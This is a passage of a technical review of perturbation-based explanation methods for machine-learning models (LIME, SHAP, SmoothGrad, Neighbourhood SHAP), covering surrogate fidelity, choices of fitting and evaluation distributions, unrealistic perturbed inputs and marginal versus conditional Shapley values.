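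f(x_ξ) = w₁x₁ξ₁ + … + w_d·x_d·ξ_d

This is linear in the noise, with weights w_i·x_i, which the other five methods return. In Ancona and colleagues' investment example, the methods that add noise return the value of an extra dollar in each investment, while the other five return each investment's total contribution. According to the rule, those five methods fail for continuous data.

However, this failure comes mostly from a difference in units. Han and colleagues trace it to a loss that compares f(x_ξ) with g(ξ), and they show that the methods return w if the loss uses g(x_ξ) instead. For LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion, this change amounts to dividing each attribution by the value of its feature. That works unless the value is already zero, because setting it to zero then reveals nothing about the feature's weight.

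w_i·x_i is also worth reporting because it shows the investor where the money will come from. And LIME does recover a linear model as a function of its on/off inputs. Han and colleagues reply that a g with on/off inputs cannot truly approximate an f with continuous ones. This objection depends on their requirement that f and g take the same inputs. A user who only wants to know what each feature contributed doesn't need to accept that requirement.

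The defence is weaker for gradient × input. As Sarpong and Commey note, its attributions add up to the change in output from a zero baseline only if the model is linear. For the cubic at x = 2, it gives 22, but the output changes by 6 between x = 0 and x = 2.

Removing features can also cause a failure that no change of units would fix. Suppose f and g are both sine waves, with f(x) = sin(πx) and x₀ = 1. If the method only keeps the feature or sets it to zero, it evaluates f only at 1 and 0. Both values are zero, so it can't distinguish f from a function that is always zero. Han and colleagues therefore recommend added noise for continuous data, or multiplied continuous noise with the corrected loss. For on/off data, they recommend LIME, KernelSHAP or occlusion. None of the eight methods suits features with several discrete values, so users would have to design their own noise.

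### The tests

Han and colleagues tested the framework on two data sets. The first, from the World Health Organization (WHO), has 2,938 records with 20 features for predicting a country's life expectancy. The second (HELOC) has 9,871 home equity credit applications with 24 features for predicting whether an applicant avoided falling 90 days behind on payments. For each data set, they trained a linear or logistic regression and three small neural networks, then explained 100 randomly chosen test points with 1,000 perturbations each.

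They computed seven of the methods twice, once with the Captum library and once by solving the approximation problem directly. The two versions of each method gave very similar results. The proofs imply this, so the test mainly confirms that the sampling and the code work.

The explanations also formed two clusters, one containing SmoothGrad and the gradient and the other containing LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient × input. These clusters match the two kinds of units, so they are not evidence that the methods within a cluster have similar neighbourhoods. The networks may also have been close to linear, and for an exactly linear model the eight methods can return only two different explanations. On HELOC, the networks reached 75% accuracy against 74% for logistic regression, and on WHO their squared error was only about 16% lower than that of linear regression.

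The recovery test used linear regression on the WHO data. SmoothGrad and the gradient returned the model's weights, and the other five methods returned the weights multiplied by the input, as the algebra requires. Han and colleagues found the same split on HELOC with logistic regression.

### What recovery cannot decide

A linear model is a weak test of these methods, because people use them to explain models that are not linear. Agarwal and colleagues concede that explaining one set of weights with another "might appear unnecessary", but regard it as a sanity check. A method that returned the wrong weights for a linear model, after allowing for units, would deserve suspicion. But a method can pass this test and still be useless for a neural network. For example, C-LIME would recover a linear model perfectly even if its noise were centred on a different applicant, because a linear model has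 the same weights for every applicant.

For the same reason, the recovery test doesn't determine how wide the noise should be. When the model is linear, SmoothGrad returns w with Gaussian noise of any width, so every width passes the test. For the cubic at zero, however, SmoothGrad's attribution changes sign as the width grows.

The proof by Agarwal and colleagues covers a slightly larger class of models, those that apply a smooth function to one weighted sum of the features, as logistic regression does. For these models, SmoothGrad and C-LIME return the weights multiplied by a common factor. The width of the perturbation distribution changes that factor, but it doesn't change the order or signs of the attributions if the function is always increasing. When features interact, the width can change both the order and the signs.

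A wider neighbourhood makes explanations more stable but may make them less faithful to the network. Agarwal and colleagues prove that a small change in x₀ can change the explanation only by a limited amount, and that doubling σ halves this limit. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) treats SmoothGrad's output as an explanation of a smoothed version of the network, so the explanation is simpler but less faithful to the original. Whether it should count as less faithful depends on the size of the changes the user wants to know about, as with Yeh and colleagues' banded function.

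Han and colleagues acknowledge that their rule leaves this decision to the user. They write that once the rule has excluded unsuitable methods, the choice "boils down to determining the perturbation neighbourhood most suitable in the given context".

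## Fitting on one distribution and scoring on another

Suppose two analysts explain the same loan refusal with different noise widths and get different attributions. If they test both surrogates on the same set of altered applications and keep the one that agrees better with the bank's model, the choice of test applications can determine which one they keep.

Burger distinguishes the fitting distribution, which supplies the changed inputs used to build a surrogate, from the evaluation distribution, which supplies the inputs used to score it. If μ is the evaluation distribution, the surrogate's error is

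D(g, f; μ) = E[(g(x) − f(x))²], with x drawn from μ

The fitting distribution does not appear in this formula and affects the error only through the surrogate g. A fidelity score therefore depends on the evaluation distribution, and the same surrogate can score well under one distribution and badly under another.

The cubic x³ − x at x₀ = 0 shows how large the difference can be. Fitting with Gaussian noise gave a line with a slope of −0.97 at σ = 0.1 and one with a slope of 2 at σ = 1. The table gives each line's score under both distributions.

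| Line | Mean squared error at σ = 0.1 | Mean squared error at σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Slope −0.97, fitted at σ = 0.1 | 0.000006 | 14.8 |
| Slope 2, fitted at σ = 1 | 0.088 | 6.0 |

Each line wins under the distribution used to fit it. For a line through the origin with slope b, the error under Gaussian noise is

6σ⁶ + σ²·(b − (3σ² − 1))²

The term 6σ⁶ is the error of the best line, and the rest is the extra error from using any other slope. A line fitted to the evaluation distribution has no extra error, so no other line can have a lower error there. The same holds for any surrogate if fitting and scoring use the same loss and model class and the sample is large enough. Testing on fresh draws from the fitting distribution guards against overfitting but doesn't remove the advantage of being scored on the distribution used for fitting.

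### Fidelity at different distances

Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018) were early to separate the two distributions, in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*. They fitted a surrogate, then measured its local fidelity, meaning its agreement with the model inside a ball around the explained input. Because the ball played no part in the fitting, they could vary its radius to see at what distance the surrogate worked.

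They trained a random forest on the half-moons data, an artificial set of two classes that form interlocking crescents, and explained it with LIME at its default settings. For the three points they examined, LIME agreed with the forest much less inside small balls around them than inside large ones. LIME gave all three points nearly the same line, although the forest's decision boundary ran in different directions near them. The line fitted the overall boundary between the crescents better than the boundary near each point.

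Their remedy was to change the fitting distribution. Their program searches outwards from the explained input until it finds a point that the model classifies differently, then draws its samples from a small ball around that point. On data about credit card defaults, average local fidelity rose from 0.67 with default LIME to 0.85. Merely narrowing LIME's kernel raised it only to 0.70. (The measure is the probability that the surrogate correctly orders two random points from different classes, so guessing gives 0.5.)

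Part of that gain comes from the match between method and test. Laugel and colleagues fitted their surrogate on a small ball near the explained input and scored it on another small ball, whereas LIME drew samples from the whole range of the data. The loss also differed, since LIME matches probabilities and local fidelity checks only the ordering of classes. If a ball does not reach the decision boundary, it contains only one class and local fidelity is undefined. A bank therefore could not use this measure with a small radius for an applicant whom the model refuses by a wide margin.

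Tan and colleagues plotted similar curves for image classifiers. They fitted surrogates using noise with standard deviation σ, drew test images from balls of radius ε around the original, and defined fidelity as 1/(1 + average squared error). Fidelity tended to peak at a radius larger than σ, rather than at the original image as one might expect.

A function with one input gives a possible reason. For f(x) = x² at x₀ = 0, the best line under Gaussian noise is flat, with g = σ². It is wrong by σ² at the explained input and exactly right at a distance of σ. If the test inputs are uniform between −ε and ε, the average squared error is

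ε⁴/5 − 2σ²ε²/3 + σ⁴

which is smallest at ε = 1.29σ. With more features, the peak moves further out because noise in many directions adds up. For a sum of 20 such squares, the best radius is about 4.7σ. In these examples, a user who wants the best fit within a given distance should choose noise with a standard deviation well below that distance.

The shape of the test region also matters. When Tan and colleagues limited the largest change in any one feature instead of the straight-line distance, fidelity peaked at a smaller radius, because a region with the same radius then includes much larger overall changes. In these extra tests, Laplace noise usually gave the highest fidelity, but Gaussian noise sometimes did better at larger radii.

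A surrogate for a whole data set can also work well in one part and badly in another. *Faithful to What?* (2025) describes a linear surrogate for a neural network that predicts Californian house prices, trained only on the middle 80% of incomes. Its fidelity score was about 0.65 both there and in the high-income tail, but 0.289 in the low-income tail, where the network was much less linear.

Scoring each surrogate on its own fitting region would hide such failures. In *Understanding surrogate explanations*, Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) fitted and scored surrogates on balls of many sizes around a point in the half-moons data. Accuracy generally rose as the ball shrank, and one coefficient changed sign. To avoid simply favouring the smallest balls, they treat coverage, the size of the region a surrogate describes, as a separate aim. If two surrogates are equally simple and accurate,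 Poyiadzi and colleagues prefer the one that covers more.

### When an average hides the explained input

Burger tested how closely a surrogate with a good overall score matches the model on the inputs closest to x₀. He trained a neural network on 2,000 half-moons points and picked 50 locations where its predicted probability was between 0.49 and 0.51. Around each one, he drew 3,000 changed inputs from a Gaussian with standard deviation 1, fitted a logistic surrogate to them, and scored it on 4,500 fresh draws from the same Gaussian.

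The overall error can be split by distance from the explained input. If the regions A₁, …, A_K don't overlap and together cover the neighbourhood, then

D(μ) = μ(A₁)·D(A₁) + … + μ(A_K)·D(A_K)

where μ(A_k) is the share of test inputs that fall into region k and D(A_k) is the average error there. A region with few test inputs has little influence on the total, however near it is to x₀.

Burger also reports a second score, Target-Model Skill, which uses an idea from weather forecasting. A forecaster who is right 95% of the time about rain in a desert may have no skill, because always predicting "dry" would do as well. Skill compares the surrogate's error with that of a simple reference predictor r:

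skill = 1 − D(g, f; μ) / D(r, f; μ)

A skill of 1 means the surrogate agrees perfectly with the model, 0 means it is no better than the reference, and a negative value means it is worse. The reference here was a constant equal to the network's average output over the fitting sample.

| Distance from the explained input | Share of test inputs | Mean squared error | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.1094 | 0.258 |
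| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.0838 | 0.580 |
| Above 0.7 | 78.3% | 0.0437 | 0.795 |
| Whole neighbourhood | 100% | 0.0536 | 0.742 |

Near the explained inputs, the surrogates' error was about twice their overall error, and most of their advantage over a constant disappeared. At the explained inputs themselves, where the network's output was about 0.5, the surrogates were off by 0.19 on average. A reader who saw only the overall skill of 0.742 would probably not expect this. The overall score is still correct for the whole neighbourhood, where the region nearest the explained inputs contributes only 9% of the total error.

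The experiment was a hard case for the surrogates because all 50 locations lay on the decision boundary, where the network's output changes quickly. Each crescent is an arc of radius 1, so noise with standard deviation 1 also spreads across most of the data. Narrower noise would have put more weight on the inputs where the surrogates did badly. However, the data had only two features, which makes the problem look milder than it would be in most tabular datasets. With ten features and the same noise, fewer than two draws in a billion would land within 0.3 of the explained input, so even a very large test sample would contain none.

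Skill also makes scores from different distributions easier to compare. On the cubic, with a constant as the reference, the line with slope −0.97 has a skill of 0.999 at σ = 0.1 and −0.48 at σ = 1. The line with slope 2 has a skill of −8.4 at σ = 0.1 and 0.40 at σ = 1. So each line does worse than the constant under the other's distribution.

### Why several explanations can score equally well

Fixing the evaluation distribution determines which surrogate has the lowest error, but it may leave several very different attributions with nearly the same error. Burger tested this on the Adult data, US census records used to predict whether someone has a high income. The model was a random forest with six features, including age, working hours, occupation and marital status. He explained each of 250 predictions using six rules for drawing the fitting sample, then scored the six resulting surrogates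 on the same 50 records, the nearest ones that the forest had not seen in training.

The basic rule drew whole records from the 150 training records nearest to the one being explained. Three other rules took this sample and shuffled some or all of its columns. Shuffling keeps every value as common as before but breaks the links between features, so a person may get someone else's marital status. The last rule was LIME's own sampler. The table's final column gives how often the feature with the largest coefficient differed from the one under the basic rule.

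| Fitting sample | Squared error on nearby records | Absolute error at the explained input | Top feature changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby records | 0.0064 | 0.043 | – |
| Nearby records, drawn again | 0.0064 | 0.044 | 8% |
| Numerical columns shuffled | 0.0064 | 0.034 | 16% |
| Categorical columns shuffled | 0.0066 | 0.034 | 18% |
| All columns shuffled | 0.0066 | 0.034 | 20% |
| LIME's own sampler | 0.0172 | 0.089 | 90% |

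Shuffling all the columns changed the top feature in one explanation out of five but hardly affected the error on nearby records. Redrawing alone changed the top feature in 8% of explanations, so random variation may account for a good part of the effect. The rest came from the change in the fitting distribution. The ranking also depends on where the error is measured. At the explained input itself (third column), the shuffled samples gave surrogates with about a fifth less error than the unshuffled ones.

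LIME's own sampler did worse on both measures, but the test does not show why, because the sampler differs from the other rules in how far its samples spread, which people they represent and how it treats the links between features. The evaluation distribution also favoured the other rules, which drew their fitting samples from nearby real records, the same kind of records used for scoring. Burger notes that this kind of test suits explanations about plausible people and may not suit those about hypothetical changes.

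A good score does not single out one explanation, partly because a coefficient can be far from its best value and barely increase the error if its feature varies little among the test inputs. In the error formula for the cubic, missing the best slope by δ adds only δ²σ² to the error, so at σ = 0.1 a slope that is wrong by 0.1 adds 0.0001.

The other reason is that features often vary together. Take the loan score z₁·z₂ + 0.7·z₃, where z₁ stands for the applicant's short credit history and z₂ for her heavy debts. Suppose that 98% of the test applications have both problems or neither, 1% have only the short history and 1% have only the debts. The attribution (1, 0, 0.7) assigns the whole interaction to her credit history. It is wrong only for the 1% with a short history but without heavy debts, whose scores it overestimates by 1, so its mean squared error is 0.01. The attribution (0, 1, 0.7)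 assigns the whole interaction to her debts and has the same error. Both errors are small because few test applications have just one of the two problems. Yet a letter based on the first attribution would name her credit history as the main reason, while one based on the second would name her debts.

Neither letter would then describe the model well, since both attributions ignore a feature that matters. The low error does not reveal this. To find out whether an explanation is one of many with similar scores, an analyst has to refit it under other sampling rules, as Burger did, and examine the coefficients as well as the error.

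### Tests that change the important features

Many methods return an attribution without a surrogate that could predict outputs, so researchers often test the attribution by changing features and measuring how much the model's output changes. Han and colleagues set the k features that an explanation ranked highest to zero or added Gaussian noise to them, then repeated the test on the k lowest-ranked features. If the explanation is good, the output should change a lot in the first test and only a little in the second.

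When they set features to zero, the best methods were LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient × input. When they added noise, SmoothGrad and the gradient did best. This held for both data sets, the highest and lowest features, and all the models they trained. They conclude that the perturbation used in the test "directly determines explanation method performance".

In Ancona and colleagues' investment example, setting the first investment to zero lowers the final capital by $105,000, while setting the second to zero lowers it by $10,000. But changing the first investment by $100 changes the final capital by only $105, while the same change to the second changes it by $1,000. A method that reports total contributions therefore scores better when the test sets investments to zero, and a method that reports slopes scores better when the test changes them slightly.

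Han and colleagues say their tests illustrate the no-free-lunch theorem, but they found the same pattern for linear regression, where the theorem does not guarantee it. The results are good evidence that the choice of test can determine which method scores best, but much of the pattern probably comes from the difference in units.

Infidelity tests every attribution on the same perturbations, which the user fixes in advance. When a test instead changes the top-ranked features, the perturbed inputs depend on the explanation, so two explanations of the same prediction are tested on different inputs. Shanklin and colleagues allow for this in their general definition of a faithfulness score, where the distribution of comparisons may depend on the explanation as well as the input.

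*Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) makes a stronger objection. Deleting one word and recording the change in output is already an attribution method, called leave-one-out, so a deletion test partly measures how closely other methods resemble it. To demonstrate this, the paper compares leave-one-out with two other methods on a classifier of film reviews built on the language model BERT. Marg averages over the words that BERT predicts are likely in place of the word being scored. HEDGE replaces all the *other* words with padding and measures how confident the classifier remains in its prediction.

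They then scored all three in three ways. Higher is better in every column.

| Method | Delete important words | Replace important words with BERT's suggestions | Pad out unimportant words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.541 | 0.378 | 0.935 |
| Marg | 0.477 | 0.391 | 0.928 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.324 | 0.978 |

Each method scores best on the test that most resembles it, much as each explanation designed to minimise infidelity scored best in its own column. Ju and colleagues conclude that researchers should not use such tests to rank attribution methods, which goes further than their results require. The deletion column correctly shows which method best finds words whose deletion changes the output, and someone may want to know that. But it is a mistake to call the top-scoring method the most faithful without naming the test. HEDGE also came last whenever Ju and colleagues deleted or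 replaced important words, so a method may still be worse under several reasonable tests.

### Does an independent test solve the problem?

The natural solution is to score every method on changed inputs that none of them used. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) does this for image classifiers. Integrated gradients often uses a black image as its baseline, so the tests fill removed pixels with the average colour of the training images to avoid sharing that baseline.

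This removes the circularity, since no method then wins merely because its definition matches the test. It improves on tests like the one in *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025), which scores surrogates on 50,000 samples weighted by a kernel equivalent to the ones used by LIME and another of the compared methods. Such a test can show how well each method solves the problem it was given, but it assumes that the kernel describes the right problem.

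An independent test still has to use some distribution. If it replaces patches with the average colour, an important patch that already has roughly that colour can look unimportant, as can happen with a baseline in LIME.

The two lines for the cubic show that using an independent test distribution may not settle which explanation scores better. Neither line was fitted at σ = 0.6 or σ = 0.8, so a test at either width is independent of both. At 0.6, the line with slope −0.97 has an error of 0.68 and the line with slope 2 has an error of 1.61. At 0.8, their errors are 3.86 and 2.32 respectively, so the line with slope 2 scores better. The two lines tie at σ = 0.71, where a third line, with slope 0.52, beats both by a wide margin.

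Larger samples would not help to choose between 0.6 and 0.8, because these errors are exact. Shanklin and colleagues make the same distinction for faithfulness measures in general. When two procedures estimate the same quantity, researchers can check which is more accurate, but procedures that use different comparison inputs usually define different quantities, so researchers have to justify choosing one over the other.

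It is safer to score explanations under several distributions and check whether their ranking holds. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) does this for the image network ConvNeXt, replacing missing pixels with noise, zeros or a blurred copy. An explanation scores higher if restoring the pixels it ranks as most important quickly makes the predicted class likely, and removing them quickly makes it unlikely. The paper's own method, Ra-NEM, scored 0.43 with noise, 0.47 with zeros and 0.26 with blurring. In the same order, RISE, which measures the effect of random masks, scored 0.27, 0.27 and 0.20, and integrated gradients scored 0.14, 0.19 and 0.16. The ranking was the same in all three cases, although the scores changed considerably.

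Ra-NEM's first place is to be expected, because Møller and colleagues trained it to maximise this score with all three replacements. RISE's lead over integrated gradients is more informative, because neither method was trained this way. It shows that the choice of replacement does not always affect the ranking, at least for these two methods on one network.

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) proposed Remove and Debias, a way of filling in removed pixels that was meant to make rankings of attribution methods agree across tests. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) compared eight attribution methods across six networks and four image data sets, and found that Remove and Debias produced rankings no more consistent than those from simple replacements. The rankings also varied greatly with the network, the data set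 and whether the test removed the most or the least relevant pixels first.

Even if all the tests agreed, they might not be relevant to a particular user. If the refused applicant wants to know how the bank's model treats people like her, real applications similar to hers are a sensible evaluation distribution. If she wants to know what would happen if she paid off her debts, the test should contain her own application with smaller debts and everything else unchanged, even if few real applicants look like that.

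## Perturbed inputs that could not occur in real data

Explanation methods sometimes generate inputs that could not occur in real data. For example, if a method adds Gaussian noise centred on zero to the debt in a loan application, and that debt is zero, about half of the perturbed applications will have negative debt.

Burger distinguishes two problems with perturbed inputs. In **distribution mismatch**, the inputs are unusual compared with the real data. For example, drawing age and mortgage separately produces too many 23-year-olds who have almost paid off a house. In **constraint violation**, the inputs break a known rule, for example by including a negative debt.

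The black-box model still returns an output for an impossible input, and the surrogate is fitted to that output like any other. The locality kernel doesn't help, because it weights inputs by their distance from the explained input, regardless of whether they are possible. The output depends on the type of model. A decision tree splits only between values in its training data, so it handles a debt of −$5,000 like a debt of zero. A neural network may continue whatever trend it learned from positive debts. Two models that agree on every real application can therefore have surrogates with different coefficients for debt.

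### How often it happens

Burger measured both problems by adding Gaussian noise to data points in two ways, independently for each feature or with the same correlations as in the data. To detect mismatch, he counted a sample as unusual if it was as atypical as the least typical 10% or so of held-out real records. To detect violations, he used five features of the Adult census data: age, education, capital gain, capital loss and weekly working hours. A sample counted as a violation if its age, capital gain or capital loss was negative, or if its weekly working hours were below 0 or above 168. He drew 5,000 samples for each of 250 people.

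| Data | Problem counted | Independent noise | Correlated noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two simulated features, correlation 0.95 | unusual | 38.3% | 1.2% |
| Radius and perimeter in breast-cancer data, correlation 0.998 | unusual | 66.4% | 11.7% |
| Radius and texture in the same data, correlation 0.31 | unusual | 7.5% | 7.3% |
| Five Adult features | impossible | 72.86% | 73.20% |

Keeping the correlations nearly removed the mismatch for strongly related features, but it did nothing about the impossible samples. Most people in the Adult data have a capital gain and a capital loss of exactly zero. Gaussian noise around zero is negative half the time, so with independent noise the chance that at least one of the two becomes negative is 1 − ½ × ½, or 75%. If the noise has correlation ρ, the chance that neither is negative is

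¼ + arcsin(ρ)/(2π)

For ρ = 0.5 this is one third, so 67% of the samples would still be impossible. Even perfectly correlated noise would leave 50% impossible, because the rule limits the values each feature can take, and correlations only describe how features vary together.

Burger's third method resampled whole records of nearby people, as in his test of fitting samples. It produced no violations, since every sample was a real person's record. But the surrogate can learn only from combinations that appear in those records. If nobody nearby has the applicant's income without her debts, resampling can't show what the model would do with such a person.

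A sample can obey the physical rules and still look unlike real records. When Burger ran LIME's own sampler on six Adult features, without capital gain and loss, only 0.2% of samples broke the physical rules, but a detector based on distances to real records flagged 36% as unusual, compared with 10% of held-out real records. Almost all the samples also had fractional ages or working hours, which never occur in the data but are probably harmless. When Burger instead shuffled the columns of nearby records, the detector flagged just 5%, probably because nearby people are similar enough that mixing their values rarely produces an unusual record.

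These rates describe only the samples. Burger points out that unrealistic samples do not prove that a surrogate is inaccurate, and that someone testing a model's robustness may want them. The objection is to using them without disclosure to explain how the model treats plausible people.

### Two features, one of which the model reads

Researchers have long disagreed about whether to compute Shapley values with realistic or independent changes. Computing them requires the model's output when only some features are known. Many methods average this output over draws of the unknown features instead of setting those features to a fixed baseline.

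- The **marginal** version draws the unknown features from the whole population, whatever the known features are.
- The **conditional** version draws them from people who share the known features.

Some papers call these "interventional" and "observational", or "off-manifold" and "on-manifold", where the manifold is the region in which real data lie.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) compares the two on a model that has two identical features but uses only one. A version for the loan case uses features that are nearly identical. Suppose the form records whether an applicant's credit history is short (x₁) and whether her oldest account is recent (x₂). Each is 1 for half of all applicants, and the two agree in 98% of cases. The model's risk score is f = x₁, so it ignores x₂. The averages for an applicant with both equal to 1 are as follows.

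| Known features | Marginal average | Conditional average |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| credit history only | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| oldest account only | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| both | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The difference comes from the third row, where we know only that her oldest account is recent. Her credit history is then almost certainly short too, so the conditional average rises to 0.98. The marginal average does not account for this link and stays at 0.50.

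A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over the two orders in which the features can become known. In the marginal version, credit history gets ½ × (0.50 + 0.50) = 0.50 and the oldest account gets 0. In the conditional version, credit history gets ½ × (0.50 + 0.02) = 0.26 and the oldest account gets ½ × (0.48 + 0) = 0.24. Each would get 0.25 in this version if the two features always agreed, as in Janzing and colleagues' example.

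The conditional Shapley value shares the credit because it measures how informative each feature is about the output when the other is unknown. Realistic inputs alone do not cause this sharing. An unpenalised linear surrogate fitted to real applications, with both features in the regression, would give coefficients of 1 and 0, because the 2% of applicants whose answers differ are enough to identify which feature matters. If the two features never differed, the real data could not separate their coefficients, and a ridge penalty would split the credit equally.

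### The case for independent changes

Janzing and colleagues defend the marginal version on causal grounds. A recent first account and a short credit history go together in the world, but inside the bank's computer they are two separate numbers, and changing one doesn't change the other. So to find out how a number affects the output, one should set it and draw the remaining numbers from their usual distribution, without conditioning on the value just set. This requires no theory of how credit histories arise, because the only causal relation involved is between the program's inputs and its output. A feature the program never uses therefore gets an attribution of zero.

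Their experiments add less than the argument does. They computed both kinds of Shapley value for linear models and found that the marginal values came closer to a "correct" attribution, defined as the coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean. But Chen and colleagues give this same formula for the marginal Shapley value of a linear model, so the experiments compared the marginal values with their own formula.

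Chen and colleagues' loan experiment has a similar bias but a more useful aim. They trained a logistic regression on loans from LendingClub, ranked each applicant's features by their marginal or conditional values, and set the top features to their population means one at a time. The predicted log odds of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This was expected because, in a logistic regression, a feature's marginal value equals the change in log odds from setting that feature to its mean. The result is still relevant to an applicant who wants to know which entries on her form to change, since the conditional ranking would lead her to change some entries that have no effect.

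Defenders of realistic changes can reply that a credit applicant may be unable to change one entry alone. For example, opening no new accounts for five years would increase both the length of her credit history and the age of her oldest account. To assess the effect of doing so, she would need a forecast of her whole application in five years, which neither kind of Shapley value provides.

### The case for realistic changes

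*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) starts from the fact that models with different formulas can give identical outputs on all real data. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are always equal in real data. Every real applicant then gets the same score from all three models below, but the models' marginal attributions for an applicant with x₁ = x₂ = 1 differ greatly.

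| Model | Marginal attribution | Conditional attribution |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | (0.5, 0) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| x₂ | (0, 0.5) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| 6x₁ − 5x₂ | (3, −2.5) | (0.25, 0.25) |

If the bank uses its model only on real applications, the differences between the marginal attributions concern cases that never arise. Training also did nothing to make the model's outputs sensible in those cases. Frye and colleagues call this a garbage-in-garbage-out problem and consider it the clearest reason to avoid marginal values. An explanation can also be misleading if the model behaves differently on perturbed inputs than on real ones.

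The best answer to this is that inputs that never occur now may occur later. If the bank takes over another lender whose records define the oldest account differently, some applications will have x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, and the three models will score them 1, 0 and 6. The marginal attributions showed in advance that the models could differ in this way, which the conditional attributions could not do.

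Frye and colleagues also tested both versions on data where they knew the right answer. They generated 10,000 points with 20 features each. In 99% of the points, all the features were noisy copies of the same hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the remaining 1%, the first five features were copies of the opposite value, which made the point an outlier. An isolation forest, which is a type of outlier detector, classified every point correctly. A correct explanation of an outlier should give the five largest attributions to its first five features. Marginal explanations failed to do this for a quarter of the outliers when there was little noise and for two thirds at the highest noise level, while conditional explanations failed far less often.

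The marginal version failed because it mixed values from different points, and many of the mixtures were outliers. This failure is strong evidence against using marginal perturbation on models that detect unusual combinations, such as fraud detectors. It is weaker evidence against using it on a credit-scoring model that mostly adds up separate contributions, because an unusual combination needn't produce an unusual output.

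Frye and colleagues also trained a random forest to predict LSD use from ten yes-or-no answers about other drugs. They then trained a separate forest for every subset of the ten answers, 1,024 in all, and computed how much accuracy each answer added on average. These numbers closely matched the conditional Shapley values of the original forest, averaged over the data. They conclude that conditional values identify the informative features. Someone who wants to explain one particular forest could object that the values reflect drug use more than they reflect that forest.

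Chen and colleagues show that conditional attribution can give credit to a feature the model doesn't use. They predicted five-year mortality with a linear model that used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index (BMI). When they added BMI to the list of features to explain, it received credit because it is correlated with the others, and the credit of the others fell. Such credit can be useful when a bank leaves a protected characteristic out of its model, because it may reveal that other features stand in for that characteristic. But it also makes the attribution for blood pressure depend on whether BMI is on the list, even though the model is the same.

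### What the choice costs

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) finds serious problems with both marginal and conditional draws. Marginal draws evaluate the model on inputs outside its data, and conditional draws require a second model of how the features are related. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the conditional distribution is usually unknown, so one has to approximate it. An error in that approximation changes the explanation even if the black-box model's outputs are exact. Marginal draws need only a sample of real records, which may help explain why, according to *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026), most commonly used software uses them.

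Marginal draws usually take all the unknown features from the same real person, so those features at least fit one another. Another method samples each feature separately, which produces even more unrealistic inputs. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) reports that analysts still rated explanations based on separate sampling the clearest.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on the application, and the two-feature example supports them. The oldest account should get zero credit if the applicant wants to know which entries the model uses, and 0.24 if a researcher wants to know how informative each entry is about the score. Calling either number "the importance of the oldest account" leaves unclear which of these it measures. The conflict disappears when the features are independent, because both versions then draw from the same distribution.

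### Neighbourhood SHAP

Both versions compare the applicant with the whole population, or with everyone who shares some of her features. Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues (2021), in *On Locality of Local Explanation Models*, restrict the comparison to people near her. Their method, Neighbourhood SHAP, draws a reference person from the data, copies some of the applicant's features onto that person and runs the model, as the marginal version does. It then weights the result by

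exp(−D²/σ²)

where D is the distance between the applicant and the reference person in the features that were not copied. The weighting works like LIME's locality kernel, but on the people who supply the missing values.

Ghalebikesabi and colleagues illustrate the method with a function that changes abruptly at x₁ = 0:

f = 2x₂² if x₁ > 0, and f = −x₂² otherwise

At x₂ = 2, the output is 8 on one side of the boundary and −4 on the other. x₁ should matter most near the boundary, since far from it a small change in x₁ does not change the output. The table gives the exact attributions of x₁ when the features are independent and standard normal, with σ = 0.5 for Neighbourhood SHAP.

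| Value of x₁ (with x₂ = 2) | Marginal Shapley value of x₁ | Neighbourhood SHAP value of x₁ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.75 | 4.31 |
| 0.5 | 3.75 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 3.75 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 3.75 | 0.00 |

The marginal value is the same everywhere to the right of the boundary because half of the population always lies to the left of it. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues found that LIME's attribution was also constant on each side. A straight line fitted close to the input does change near the boundary, but it gives x₂ a positive slope for x₁ between −0.4 and 0, where raising x₂ lowers the output. The output's slope in x₂ is 8 to the right of the boundary and −4 to the left, so the average turns positive once more than a third of the neighbourhood lies to the right.

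Nearby references also make the mixed inputs more realistic. If the data form a ring, combining one person's first coordinate with a distant person's second coordinate often gives a point off the ring, but the mixture stays close to the ring when the two people are near each other on it. On four public data sets, classifiers trained to tell real records from mixed ones did significantly worse when the references came from a smaller neighbourhood. Unlike the conditional version, the method still gives zero to a feature that the model ignores.

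Neighbourhood SHAP still requires a choice of width, σ. As σ grows, the attributions approach their ordinary marginal values. As σ shrinks, they all go to zero because the reference people become copies of the applicant. The attributions add up to the difference between f(x₀) and the local average, so their signs can differ from those under ordinary SHAP. For example, an applicant whose risk score is above the national average but below the average for similar people has a positive total under ordinary SHAP and a negative one under Neighbourhood SHAP. Small neighbourhoods also give noisy results where data are sparse. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues suggest plotting the attributions over a range of widths, which requires no further runs of the model because only the weights change.

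### Removing words and sentences

The simplest way to perturb text is to delete words. Deleting "film" from "the film was not good" leaves an ungrammatical sentence, while deleting "not" leaves a normal one with the opposite meaning. LIME for text deletes many words at once, so most of its samples are ungrammatical.

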